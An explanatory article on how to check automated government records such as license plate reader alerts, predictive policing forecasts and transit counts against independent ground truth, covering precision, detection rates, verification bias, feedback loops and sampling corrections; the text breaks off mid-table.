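# Checking AI-generated government records against the world they describe

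## What a model-generated record is and how it can be checked

Government agencies keep databases that record, for example, which cars passed a toll gate, which vehicles blocked a bus lane, how many passengers boarded at a stop and where someone fired a gun. Clerks, officers and conductors used to write these entries, but software now writes many of them using data from cameras, microphones and other sensors. A model-generated record is an entry in a government database whose content comes wholly or partly from software's interpretation of sensor or other data. The model is the program that interprets the data, for instance by turning a photograph of a license plate into letters and digits.

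The system also alerts officers if the plate is on a hot list, a police list of plates wanted in connection with theft or other crimes. In late June 2026, two such alerts led police in Plymouth, Minnesota, to surround a Range Rover in a store parking lot. The driver, Joel Feder, reviews cars and had this one on loan from its manufacturer. Its plate was 34 10 DTM, with the 10 in smaller type. According to CBS News' *Flock cameras wrongly flag plates as stolen*, someone in California had entered a stolen plate in the national crime database as 34 DTM, with digits missing. The cameras came from Flock Safety, which works with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies.

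### From a passing car to a stored record

AAMVA's *License Plate Reader Program Best Practices Guide* (2025), from the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, divides the process into steps, the first of which is detecting a vehicle. A fixed reader may use a wire loop in the road, a laser or an infrared beam, while a reader on a patrol car usually searches its own video for anything that looks like a plate. If the equipment doesn't detect a car, it takes no photograph and the database has no record of the car. Sometimes the camera takes a photograph but captures nothing useful. Many temporary plates lack the coating that reflects light back to the camera, so readers can make them out only by day or under artificial visible light. If a wanted car goes unrecorded in this way, it is a miss, meaning a real event for which the system made no record. Failures to read plates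 can also cost money. The E-470 toll authority in Colorado attributed a loss of 8 percent of its toll revenue in late 2023 to misread or illegible plates.

Once the software has an image, it has to find the plate among bumper stickers and other lettering, separate the characters from the background, and identify each one. B and 8 look alike, as do 6 and G. In Española, New Mexico, officers handcuffed a 12-year-old after a plate reader misread the final 2 on her sister's plate as a 7, according to a lawsuit described in CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong*. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) reports that officers in Sherwood, Arkansas, held a couple at gunpoint, with their six-week-old baby in the back seat, after another misread. The institute is suing over such cameras, but an officer at the scene also blamed the camera.

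Plate-recognition software assigns a confidence level to each character, and someone has to decide how much confidence is enough to send an alert. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told Feder in The Drive's *Flock's CEO Finally Faced Me After My Wrongful Stop* that if the software is 99 percent confident of four letters but only 80 percent confident of the fifth, the system keeps the image and sends no alert. He would not give the cut-off. With any cut-off, a stolen car with mud on the last letter of its plate can drive past without an alert even when the software's best guess at that letter is right.

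Next the system applies a rule or consults a list, and the result can be wrong even if the reading was correct. In 2020 police in Aurora, Colorado, matched a family's Colorado plate to a stolen motorcycle from Montana and made the mother and her family, including a 6-year-old, lie face down on hot pavement. AAMVA treats identifying the issuing state as optional for the software, so the officer has to do it when the software doesn't.

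Accounts of the Plymouth stop differ on which step failed. Hoggard (2026), in *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops*, attributed the error to the camera, and Feder at first wrote that the software had not registered the small digits. But the company's spokesman, whom the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, said that the software correctly found the characters 34 DTM and that no setting excluded plates with additional characters. By his account, a full-size 10 would have made no difference, because police often have only part of a plate and still want the alert. If he is right, a sharper camera would not have prevented the stop. The same rule also flagged other cars. An officer told Feder that four more vehicles with plates of the form 34 ## DTM were setting off readers around Minnesota that week.

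A list can also be accurate when it is written and wrong a month later. Langley gives the example of a rental car that the rental company reports stolen and the customer later returns. The car stays listed as stolen in the national database unless the police department that made the entry removes it. Another department can suppress the alert in its own Flock system, but plate readers in the next town will still flag the car. Local copies of a list also become outdated. Roberts and Casanova (2012), in *Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR) Use by Law Enforcement*, a guide for the police chiefs' association, reported that 17 of 40 agencies in a 2009 survey refreshed their hot lists once a day. Many agencies now have live connections, but these don't correct outdated entries in the original list.

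A person may then review the record. Roberts and Casanova wanted officers to confirm that the software had read the plate correctly, that the issuing state matched, and that the reason for the listing still held. AAMVA likewise tells officers to validate a reading before they act on it. This review works only if the person doing it pays attention. The 10 was plainly visible in the photograph that police showed Feder. Route Fifty's *Human review, responsibility should be the 'core feature' of AI solutions* reports that cameras on New York buses led the transit authority to ticket about 3,800 vehicles by mistake in 2024, more than 870 of them legally parked, although the authority claimed that its staff reviewed the cases.

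According to Roberts and Casanova, a plate reader's database record contains a close-up of the plate, a wider color image, the plate's characters as text, the coordinates, the date and time, and the identity of the camera. A slow clock or wrong coordinates would attach a correct reading to the wrong time or street. Flock deletes records after 30 days by default, so anyone who wants to look at the picture again may have only that long.

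### Ground truth and degrees of independence

To find out whether a record is right, someone has to learn what happened from another source. Ground truth is the best available account of what happened that does not rely on the system being tested. It can still be wrong, because observers and inspectors make mistakes. By 1972, scientists who interpreted aircraft and satellite images were using the phrase "ground truth" for data about the materials on the earth's surface. An independent check compares the record with ground truth from a source that does not share the system's sensor, software or verdict. Actual checks vary widely in how well they meet that standard.

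The check that takes the least effort is to have a person look at the same image again. The reviewer can catch a 2 that the software read as a 7, an out-of-state plate, or a missing 10. This replaces the software's interpretation with a human one, but it still relies on what the camera captured. It cannot find a car that was never photographed, a digit hidden behind a plate frame, or a parking sign just outside the picture. If the reviewer sees the software's answer before looking, the check isn't independent of that answer either.

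A second sensor can reveal some of what the first one missed. An agency could count cars with a wire loop in the road and compare the total with the number of photographs. The comparison could show that forty cars were missing, but not which forty, or whether the software had read the others correctly. The two devices also have to work independently. Some fixed readers use such a loop to trigger the camera, so a car that fails to trip it is missing from both counts. Two cameras on one pole have a similar weakness, because fog or glare that obscures one camera's view will probably obscure the other's.

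An observer at the scene doesn't rely on the camera or the software, and can note a car with an unreadable plate or a temporary sign that changes who may park there. Las Vegas, which has used camera-based parking enforcement since 2020, may require officers to examine the scene and take more pictures. Its parking manager told Route Fifty that the software cannot fully interpret temporary signs and unusual conditions. But an observer covers one place for a few hours, gets tired, and cannot tell from the look of a passing car whether its owner has reported it stolen. An officer who arrives after an event can examine only the evidence that remains.

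Physical inspection can reveal facts that aren't visible from the roadside. In 2024 Nevada investigators put two suspected stolen SUVs on a hot list, and a plate reader alert helped lead them to a house. When they searched it under a warrant, AAMVA reports, they found that both vehicles carried fraudulent identification numbers, which reading the plates could not have shown. Inspection is slow and expensive, so agencies can afford few inspections. The object also has to stay where it is, which a buried pipe does but a car passing through an intersection does not.

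None of this helps much if the list is wrong and the checker consults the same list. Brian Hofer, a privacy advocate whom officers held at gunpoint in 2018 after a plate reader flagged his car, told CBS News that a plate can match a wrong entry and a manual check will then confirm the match. An officer in Plymouth who typed 34 DTM into the national database would have got the same result as the camera. A call to the company that owned the Range Rover draws on a different source, and is a better check of whether someone stole the car than any number of extra photographs.

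### Counting the right and wrong records

An evaluator who has the ground truth can sort every case into one of four categories. In an invented example, 1,000 cars pass a plate reader in a day, and someone reliably establishes that 10 of them are actually wanted. The plate reader sends 8 alerts.

| | Car is wanted | Car is not wanted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System sent an alert | 6 (correct alerts) | 2 (false alarms) | 8 |
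| System sent no alert | 4 (misses) | 988 (correctly left alone) | 992 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

A false alarm is a record of an event that did not happen or did not meet the rule. To count correct alerts, misses and false alarms, the evaluator also needs a matching rule, which sets how far apart in time and place a system record and an observed event can be and still count as the same event. If an observer records a car at 10:02 and the system records it at 10:03, the pair counts as a correct alert with a one-minute tolerance, but as one miss and one false alarm with a ten-second tolerance.

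Three measures come out of the table:

- Precision is the share of the system's positive records that are right: 6 / (6 + 2) = 75%.
- Detection rate is the share of real events that the system recorded: 6 / (6 + 4) = 60%.
- Overall accuracy is the share of all cases, positive or not, that the system got right: (6 + 988) / 1,000 = 99.4%.

The third figure, overall accuracy, makes the system look best but is the least useful. A reader that never issued an alert would be right about all 990 unwanted cars and wrong about all 10 wanted ones, for an overall accuracy of 99.0%. When the events of interest are rare, overall accuracy mostly reflects cases like the 988 unwanted cars that the system correctly left unflagged. Precision and detection rate exclude those cars. An agency that follows up only its alerts can fill in the top row and calculate precision, but it can't calculate the detection rate,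 because the 4 misses are among the 992 unflagged cars.

Changing the confidence threshold moves the two measures in opposite directions. Here is the same invented reader on the same day, at three settings.

| Threshold | Correct alerts | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Detection rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4 | 0 | 6 | 100% | 40% | 99.4% |
| Middle | 6 | 2 | 4 | 75% | 60% | 99.4% |
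| Loose | 9 | 21 | 1 | 30% | 90% | 97.8% |

On the strict setting, every alert is correct, but the plate reader misses most of the wanted cars. On the loose setting, it catches nearly all of them, but seven in ten alerts send police after the wrong car. Overall accuracy is the same in the first two rows. The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Police looking for an abducted child may accept many false alarms, as long as officers check each alert before they draw a weapon.

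Precision also depends on how common wanted cars are where the reader is placed. Suppose the same reader, at the middle setting, is on a road where 10,000 cars pass and again only 10 are wanted. If it still catches 6 of them and flags about 2 in every 990 other cars, it now produces about 20 false alarms. Its detection rate stays at 60%, but its precision drops from 75% to about 23%, while its overall accuracy rises slightly, to nearly 99.8%.

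Feder asked Langley about Flock's advertised 99 percent success rate, pointing out that at roughly 20 billion plate readings a month, a 1 percent error rate would mean 200 million errors. Langley answered that wrong alerts were the real concern, and he has a point, since most misreadings match nothing on any list and lead to no stop. He said officers question fewer than one alert in a million. But that figure counts only the doubts officers raised, so it would measure precision only if they noticed and reported every wrong alert.

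In Feder's own case, whether the alert on the Range Rover counts as correct depends on what the evaluator checks. It is correct if the test is whether the characters on the hot list appeared on the plate, which is roughly how Flock's spokesman described it, but a false alarm if the test is whether the car carried a stolen plate.

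## Why a system's own records can mislead

Most of a license plate reader's alerts can be wrong even if it reads 96 percent of plates correctly, because so few of the cars that pass it are wanted by police.

### Rare events

In a hypothetical city, cameras read 1,000,000 plates in a month. The cars include 100 wanted ones, and the system catches 95 of them. It misreads 4 percent of plates, and 0.6 percent of those misreadings happen to match a plate on the hot list.

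- Misread plates: 1,000,000 × 4% = 40,000
- False alarms: 40,000 × 0.6% = 240
- Share of alerts that are wrong: 240 / (240 + 95) = about 72%

An officer in this city who gets an alert should assume that the car is probably not wanted. Only about one in 4,200 unwanted cars sets off a false alarm, but the city has 999,900 of them, which makes about 240 false alarms, and only 100 wanted cars that could set off a correct alert.

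| Change to the example | True alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 240 | 72% |
| The software misreads 2% of plates | 95 | 120 | 56% |
| Misreadings land on a listed plate twice as often | 95 | 480 | 83% |
| Ten times as many wanted cars pass | 950 | 240 | 20% |

The third row shows roughly what happens if an agency doubles its hot list by adding cars that never drive past its cameras. With the other numbers unchanged, the software would have to misread fewer than 0.2 percent of plates for nine in ten alerts to be right. The example counts only false alarms caused by misreadings. Outdated entries and partial plates such as 34 DTM would add more.

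Some systems that look for rare events have high precision. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people in a public place with a watch list. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's system in London in 2024–25 were true, a precision of 99.5 percent. The system disregarded any match with a similarity score below 0.6, so this figure does not account for people on the list who walked past and scored 0.58.

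### Checking only what the system flagged

Medical researchers call this gap partial verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate cancer screening, in which doctors recommend a biopsy only if a man's blood test for prostate-specific antigen is above a cut-off, such as 4 ng/ml. They therefore learn how many of the positive tests were right, but little about cancer in the men below the cut-off. Police in the invented city could likewise investigate all 335 alerts and still not know whether the cameras had missed 5 wanted cars or 500.

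Checking a few unflagged cases can make an agency's records more misleading if it then pools everything it has checked. Suppose a camera system looks at 10,000 parked cars and flags 500 as illegally parked. Staff check all 500 and find that 400 are. They also check 190 of the 9,500 unflagged cars, chosen at random, and find 4 more violations. In the pooled results, the system caught 400 of 404 violations, a detection rate of 99 percent.

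But the staff checked every flagged car and only one unflagged car in fifty. A correction that Begg and Greenes proposed in 1983 takes the proportion of violations among the checked cars in each group and applies it to the unchecked cars in the same group. The staff found violations in 4 of the 190 unflagged cars they checked, which implies about 200 among all 9,500 unflagged cars. By this estimate, the system caught 400 of about 600 violations, or 67 percent.

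The pooled figures also understate how well the system handles legally parked cars. They include 286 such cars, of which it wrongly flagged 100, so it seems to have left only 65 percent alone. The corrected figure is about 99 percent. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes both errors. When only patients who test positive get the better test, the detection rate comes out too high and the share of healthy patients correctly cleared (specificity) comes out too low.

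The correction requires staff to check some unflagged cases, without choosing them because they look suspicious. It also becomes unreliable when the check finds few misses, as *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports. If staff in the parking example had happened to find 1 violation among the 190 cars, the estimated detection rate would be 89 percent; if they had found 8, it would be 50 percent.

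Checking flagged and unflagged cases by different methods also distorts the results. A city might send an officer to each flagged car but only glance at a photograph of the others. The radiology review warns that using a better test for the positives than for the negatives makes a system look better at both tasks. It cites a study of lung scans in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had the reference test, an X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of a clot.

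Researchers often overlook verification bias even when their sole purpose is to measure accuracy. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26 percent had verification bias that the researchers had not recognized. It also cites a review of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease, 31 of which had the bias.

### Records that steer later collection

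The cameras in these examples cover the same streets regardless of what they record, but predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen. Police patrol those places, and the crimes they find there go into the records used for the next forecast.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because a national health survey asks people about their drug use, which gives an estimate that doesn't come from the police. They combined the survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's demographics, to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square. By their estimate, drug users were spread fairly evenly, apart from differences in population density. But two clusters of largely poor, non-white neighborhoods, around West Oakland and International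 Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor of such software. Like some earthquake models, the algorithm treats each event as making others nearby more likely for a while. Using Oakland's records for 2011, it would have sent police mostly to neighborhoods that already had too many arrests relative to drug use. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. Lum and Isaac also simulated police finding 20 percent more crime wherever the software sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The software's forecasts for the targeted places then rose further and further above its forecasts for everywhere else.

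PredPol has called such criticism off-base and pointed out that its algorithm uses no data on race, but the location of past arrests can carry the same pattern. The Markup (2021) raised a better point, that Lum and Isaac did not study predictions that any police department had used. It also noted that few independent studies of real predictions exist, because the companies haven't released their raw data.

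Lum replied to other objections in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. One was that PredPol uses crime reports rather than arrests. She answered that the Oakland data included reports that had not led to an arrest, and that residents' reporting also varies between neighborhoods. Critics also said that people don't always take drugs where they live. She conceded that the estimates assume drug crime follows users' homes, but about 65 percent of the incidents were for possession, and she cited research that most drug use happens indoors. The mismatch between drug arrests and estimated drug crime depends partly on this assumption, but the feedback result requires only that patrols find extra crime where they go. A third objection was that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime. Lum said the study used drug crime because outside data on it were available,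 and that the argument applied to any model trained on uncorrected police records.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved a more general version with a simple model in which one officer covers two districts, A and B.

1. An urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each crime on record in B.
2. Each day the precinct draws a ball at random and puts it back. Red sends the officer to A, and black to B.
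3. If the officer finds a crime, the precinct adds another ball of the same color. Otherwise the urn stays as it is.
4. The precinct learns nothing that day about the other district.

Even if the two districts have exactly the same crime rate, the urn need not settle at half red and half black. The long-run share of red balls is random and follows a beta distribution whose shape depends only on how many balls of each color were in the urn at the start. If it began with one of each, every split from all red to all black is equally likely. The department could end up sending nine patrols in ten to A purely because of a few early draws.

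Now suppose that the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B. With n_A red balls and n_B black ones, the probability that the next added ball is black is

0.11 × n_B / (0.10 × n_A + 0.11 × n_B).

If half the balls are black, the chance that the next ball is black is 52.4 percent. At 60 percent black, the chance is 62.3 percent, and at 90 percent it is 90.8 percent. The chance is always a little higher than the current black share, so that share keeps drifting upward. Ensign and colleagues show that it reaches 100 percent in the limit, which means District B ends up with all of the patrols even though it has barely more crime than A.

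An auditor who checked every record in the urn would find that the crime happened where and when the officer wrote it down, and would calculate a precision of 100 percent. The error is in treating the number of records from each district as a measure of crime there.

Calls from residents reduce the bias, because people can report a crime in a district that the officer didn't visit that day, but they don't remove it. Suppose residents' reports and officers' own records count equally. If the crime rate is 10 percent in district A and 11 percent in the other district, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive puts A's share of patrols only about one percentage point too low. With rates of 10 and 30 percent, A gets about 18 percent of the patrols although it has 25 percent of the crime. The bias is therefore larger when the districts differ more, which is also when a forecast would be most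 useful.

One correction is to discard the records of some crimes that patrols find. If police go to area A on 90 percent of days and area B on 10 percent, the department drops 90 percent of the records of crimes that officers discover in A and 10 percent of those in B. If the two areas have equal crime rates, they end up with equal numbers of records, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. Alternatively, the department can keep every record but give it less weight the more often police visit the area. Both methods change only the data that goes into the software, so the department doesn't need the vendor's code.

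Ensign and colleagues tested this with the Oakland data. Based on estimated drug use, the busiest region should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols split between the two busiest regions. In the urn simulation, it received all of them without the correction, and its share settled near the right figure with it. Under PredPol's own algorithm, the share fluctuated wildly between simulated years without the correction and fluctuated around the right figure with it. But these results assume that officers discover crime, and residents report it, in proportion to how much there is. Ensign and colleagues say that considerable evidence contradicts this assumption for residents' reports, and that their fix might not work without it. Reweighting also can't recover anything about a district that police never visit.

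### Errors that count only when someone reports them

A vendor can calculate an accuracy rate by counting the errors its customers report and treating every other alert as correct, as one gunshot-detection company has done. Suppose a system sends 1,000 alerts, 300 of them wrong, and officers report one in twenty of the wrong ones. The vendor counts 15 errors and can advertise 98.5 percent accuracy, although only 70 percent of the alerts were correct. If officers stop reporting errors, the advertised figure rises to 100 percent.

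Hospitals show how much such reporting can leave out. Investigators from the US health department's inspector general identified 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018, then asked the hospitals about them. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that, of the 266 events on which hospitals replied, 49 percent were missing from the hospitals' own reporting and surveillance systems, and it was unclear whether another 16 percent had been captured. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that staff often did not regard the event as harm, or said that recording it was not standard practice. The 49 percent doesn't transfer to plate readers, because patient harm differs from false alerts. But these hospitals had systems for recording harm and staff whose job was to use them, while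 a patrol officer who has just let an innocent driver go may have no time to report the false alert and no form for doing so.

Drivers in England had even less evidence with which to challenge an official record. Some motorways have variable speed limits, which electronic signs display and cameras enforce. On some, the cameras lagged behind the signs, by about 10 seconds according to Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding*. A driver could pass a sign that had just gone up to 60 mph while the camera was still enforcing the lower limit. To object, the driver would have had to remember the sign weeks later and trust that memory over the record.

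Someone objected to an alleged offence, and in September 2025 National Highways, the agency that runs the roads, told the government about a fault on the M5 motorway. It then found the same fault at other sites. That December, the transport minister, Lightwood, told Parliament in *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network* that the affected cameras had produced about 2,650 false records since 2021, out of roughly 6 million. That is about 0.04 percent, but the fault had gone on for four years, and a false record did not add to the count of known errors if the driver paid without complaint. Police cancelled tens of thousands of speed awareness courses, including those of unaffected drivers. The total of 2,650 may grow, because the camera upgrade that introduced the fault began in 2019 and Lightwood told the agency to search back to that year.

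### When the system changes and the world doesn't

Better record-keeping can make a problem appear to be getting worse when it isn't. In 2012 the inspector general found that hospitals failed to capture 86 percent of harm events, according to TechTarget. If the true number of events has stayed the same since then, cutting the share missed from 86 to 49 percent would have more than tripled the number on file. A new sensor, a software update or a different threshold can have the same effect.

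In March 2026, the Chicago Transit Authority (CTA) raised its count of 2025 rides from 319.2 million to 338.0 million. Bus operators use the farebox to record passengers who pay cash or ride free, and they miss some. Staff used to estimate how many by comparing video with the farebox totals. Between early 2024 and early 2025, the CTA installed new fareboxes that captured a different share of these rides. The old adjustment for missed rides was no longer accurate, so the agency published estimates for most of 2025.

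According to a CTA memo (2026), automatic counters at the bus doors showed about 10 percent more riders than the fare system did. The agency had found no systematic undercount in its fare-card data, so it attributed the whole gap to the farebox, which meant the farebox had missed about a third of the riders it should have recorded. To correct for this, the CTA increases the farebox count by half, so 100 recorded riders become 150.

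The revision makes it hard to say how much ridership grew. The CTA's 2024 total was 309.2 million rides, according to METRO Magazine's *Chicago Regional Transit Ridership Hits Post-Pandemic High* (2025). Growth from that total was 3.2 percent using the original 2025 figure and 9.3 percent using the revised one. CTA attributes most of the increase to more people riding without paying, which would be a real change, but the method changed at the same time and the agency did not recount 2024. It had also begun adding unpaid rail rides to its totals only in January 2025, so even the original 2025 figure may not be comparable with the 2024 total. The CTA's revision alone added more rides than the 12.3 million increase from 2024 to 2025 that RTA's *Regional transit ridership continues to grow in 2025* (2026) had announced in January 2026 for the region's three operators combined.

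The increase was also uneven. The 79th Street bus gained about 1.1 million rides, or 22 percent, while routes where most people pay by card gained little or lost some. Anyone who compared bus routes between 2024 and 2025 without knowing about the fareboxes would have seen an apparent sudden boom in ridership on the South and West Sides. Steinke (2026), in *CTA revises ridership upward by 19 million trips after methodology update*, reports that CTA officials encouraged researchers to revisit their earlier analyses. Even the revised route figures need some care, because the CTA applies one adjustment citywide. If the operators on a route record fewer free rides than average, that route's total is still too low.

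Changing a system's threshold can sharply change its records even when the world they describe stays the same. British police search a database of more than 19 million custody photographs for faces that resemble a suspect's. After a laboratory review found that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under, police chiefs raised the confidence threshold in September 2024. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56 to 14 percent, according to documents described in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey). Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the next month. A chart of potential matches would show a collapse and a recovery caused by the threshold, but not how many of the lost leads had been correct.

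Sometimes a change in how a system records the world goes unnoticed until somebody compares its data with evidence from the ground. In 2020 Ceccherini and colleagues used a satellite-based map of forest loss to report that logging in several EU countries had risen abruptly from 2015, by 54 percent in Finland and 36 percent in Sweden, and warned that this would hamper the EU's climate policy. In *Harvested area did not increase abruptly*, Breidenbach, Ellison and colleagues compared the map with more than 120,000 observations by field crews on 44,000 forest plots in the two countries. They found that after 2015 the map had abruptly become better at detecting logging, including thinning, which removes only some of the trees. They estimated that the reported increases were too high by 188 percent in Finland and 851 percent in Sweden.

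In response to earlier critics, Ceccherini and colleagues had already lowered their estimate to 35 percent for the two countries combined, after people classified more than 5,000 points by eye. They maintained that the increase was real, partly because a fault in the map should have shown up in every country. Breidenbach and colleagues answered that the behavior of the map's algorithm can change in one region and not another. They also objected that the people classifying the points had dated the tree loss using images from Landsat, the same satellites used to make the map. If Landsat missed a felling at first and detected it later, the map and the check by eye would both give the same wrong date.

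Breidenbach and colleagues' own check partly has this problem too. Field crews can only estimate the year of logging, so where the map also had a date, the researchers used the map's. Their ground truth is therefore more independent of the map on whether logging took place than on when it did.

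## How to choose what to check and correct the totals

An agency can rarely check every case, so to estimate both precision and the detection rate, it draws one random sample from the flagged cases and another from the unflagged ones and scales up the results. Programs that inspect buried pipes and farmland do this.

### Two samples and one total

In an invented city, software examines aerial images of 10,000 building sites and flags 1,000 sites for breaking a safety rule. Inspectors visit 200 randomly chosen flagged sites and find violations at 140. They also visit 300 randomly chosen unflagged sites and find violations at 6.

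| | Flagged sites | Unflagged sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sites in the group | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Sites visited | 200 | 300 |
| Violations found | 140 | 6 |
| Share of visited sites with a violation | 70% | 2% |
| Estimated violations in the group | 700 | 180 |

The city therefore has about 700 + 180 = 880 violations. The software's precision is 70 percent, and its detection rate is 700 / 880, or about 80 percent. Pooling the 500 visits would repeat the mistake from the parking example and put the total at 2,920.

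In symbols, with N for the number of sites in a group, p for the share of visited sites with a violation, and F and U for flagged and unflagged:

- Estimated total = N_F × p_F + N_U × p_U
- Detection rate = N_F × p_F / (N_F × p_F + N_U × p_U)

The second line is the Begg and Greenes correction from the parking example. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) explains this correction for medical tests. As with the parked cars, inspectors must not choose which unflagged sites to check based on how suspicious they look.

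Random selection needs a list to select from. Building sites are easy to list, but a gunshot detector has no list of moments when it reported nothing, so the agency has to create one, for instance by dividing the month into one-hour blocks at each sensor. *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2013) requires that every unit have a chance of selection above zero and that staff know that chance for each unit they select. A site behind a locked gate has no chance of a visit. If inspectors can't get into 30 of the 300 unflagged sites, they should report that number and not count those sites as free of violations.

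### Where the uncertainty comes from

Another random sample would have given a somewhat different total. The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies between samples. With n for the number of sites visited in each group, the formula that Olofsson and colleagues use for maps becomes:

Standard error = √[ N_F² × p_F(1 − p_F) / (n_F − 1) + N_U² × p_U(1 − p_U) / (n_U − 1) ]

For the building sites:

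- Flagged: 1,000² × 0.70 × 0.30 / 199 = about 1,055
- Unflagged: 9,000² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 299 = about 5,310
- Standard error: √(1,055 + 5,310) = about 80
- 95% interval: 880 ± 1.96 × 79.8 = about 724 to 1,036

If the city repeated the exercise many times, about 95 percent of intervals calculated this way would include the true total. The unflagged sites contain only a fifth of the estimated violations but account for 83 percent of the variance, the quantity under the square root. Each violation found at an unflagged site represents 30 in the city, compared with 5 for each one found at a flagged site. Finding a seventh violation among the 300 unflagged sites checked would have raised the estimated total to 910.

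The detection rate is also much less certain than the precision. The 95 percent interval is about 64 to 76 percent for precision and about 67 to 93 percent for the detection rate. An agency that reports "80 percent detected" without the interval claims more certainty than its 500 visits can support.

If the city can make another 100 visits, it should check unflagged sites. That would cut the margin of error on the total from 156 to about 139, whereas checking 100 more flagged sites would cut it only to 152. But a city that mainly cares about false alarms needs to check more flagged sites. If it expects a precision of around 70 percent and wants a margin of error of 5 percentage points, it has to check about 323 flagged sites (1.96² × 0.70 × 0.30 / 0.05²).

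The formula assumes that the visited sites are a tiny part of each group, but they include a fifth of the flagged sites. Allowing for this would narrow the interval slightly, to about 728 to 1,032. The formula also gives a symmetric interval, which is a poor approximation when the estimate depends on six finds. An exact calculation for the unflagged group gives a range of about 0.7 to 4.3 percent, or roughly 65 to 390 misses. The plain formula gives 37 to 323, so it understates how many misses there could be.

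A small pilot can show where to send the rest of the inspectors. *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025) works through an example with forest loss in Nepal. The pilot checked 100 units of land in each of six groups. It found forest loss in 85 of the units mapped as loss and in only 1 of those mapped as stable land without forest. But that stable land covered 46 percent of the country, while mapped loss covered less than 2 percent, and over half of the estimated loss was outside the area mapped as loss. To bring the standard error down to 10 percent of the estimated loss, the plan needed 571 checks on the stable land without forest and only 73 in the mapped loss.

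### When the sample finds no misses

Suppose the inspectors had found no violations at the 300 unflagged sites. The standard error for that group would be zero, but the city still couldn't rule out a violation rate of 1 percent among all unflagged sites, which would mean 90 misses. At that rate, 300 random visits would find no violations about 5 percent of the time, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05.

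The general version, called the rule of three, is that after n random checks that find nothing, the upper 95 percent limit on the true rate is about 3 / n. With 90 misses, the software would have detected 700 of 790, or 89 percent, so finding no misses in a sample of 300 is still decent evidence that this software misses little.

Checking a random sample of unflagged cars would be nearly useless for the city whose cameras read 1,000,000 plates a month and missed 5 wanted cars. Staff who checked 300 unflagged cars would almost certainly find no wanted car, and the rule of three would then give an upper limit of about 10,000 misses. They would need to check hundreds of thousands of cars to lower that limit to a handful.

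Finding no cases in a group also causes a problem when an agency plans its next sample. One of the six groups in the Nepal pilot had no forest loss among its 100 checks, so the planning formula would have assigned it no checks. Tyukavina and colleagues recommend replacing the zero with a small assumed rate, such as 0.0001.

Software can extend the search for rare misses if people then check what it finds. In *Counting the Uncounted*, Rafe and Das (2026) estimated how many Texas police crash reports mention a pregnant person involved in the crash, which the state's database has no field for. A keyword search of 5,018,079 written accounts by officers flagged 6,840, and a model called Jev, which returns a probability and no text, confirmed 5,333 of these. To find accounts the keywords had missed, the researchers ran Jev on a random sample of 499,306 unflagged ones, and it picked out 45. Human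 readers reached a decision on 42 of them and confirmed 14. Scaled up to the state, this implies about 148 missed crashes, so the keyword search had found about 97 percent. Rafe and Das put the total at 5,467, with a 95 percent interval of 5,306 to 5,577.

This estimate assumes that Jev caught every pregnancy among the unflagged accounts it read. Such cases are too rare for random reading to test that, so people mostly read the accounts that Jev had come closest to picking out. They read 1,446, including all 546 that Jev had scored at 0.10 or above but not picked out. None described a pregnancy, and one was unclear. Even so, Rafe and Das calculate that up to 133 more cases could be missing statewide, counting only accounts that Jev scored above its minimum.

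The human readers worked from the same text as the model, so they could tell whether Jev had read an account correctly, but not whether the officer had left out a pregnancy. Judging by Texas birth statistics, the accounts mention only about 3 percent of the pregnant drivers expected in these crashes.

### Correcting a raw rate with known error rates

Sometimes an agency has only the system's raw rate and an estimate of its errors from an earlier test. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978, combines the two:

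True rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (detection rate + specificity − 1)

Specificity is the share of cases without an event that the system correctly does not flag. In the city with the building sites, the raw rate is 10 percent, because the software flagged 1,000 of 10,000 sites. It wrongly flagged 300 of the estimated 9,120 sites without violations, so its specificity is 96.7 percent. With a detection rate of 79.5 percent, the corrected rate is (0.10 − 0.033) / (0.795 − 0.033), or 8.8 percent. This necessarily matches the earlier estimate of 880 violations, because the error rates came from the same visits.

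The danger is in borrowing error rates from somewhere else. Suppose the city had never sent out inspectors and took its figures from the vendor's test in another city, where the detection rate was 80 percent. Here is what it would get for different specificities:

| Specificity in the other city | Corrected rate | Estimated violations |
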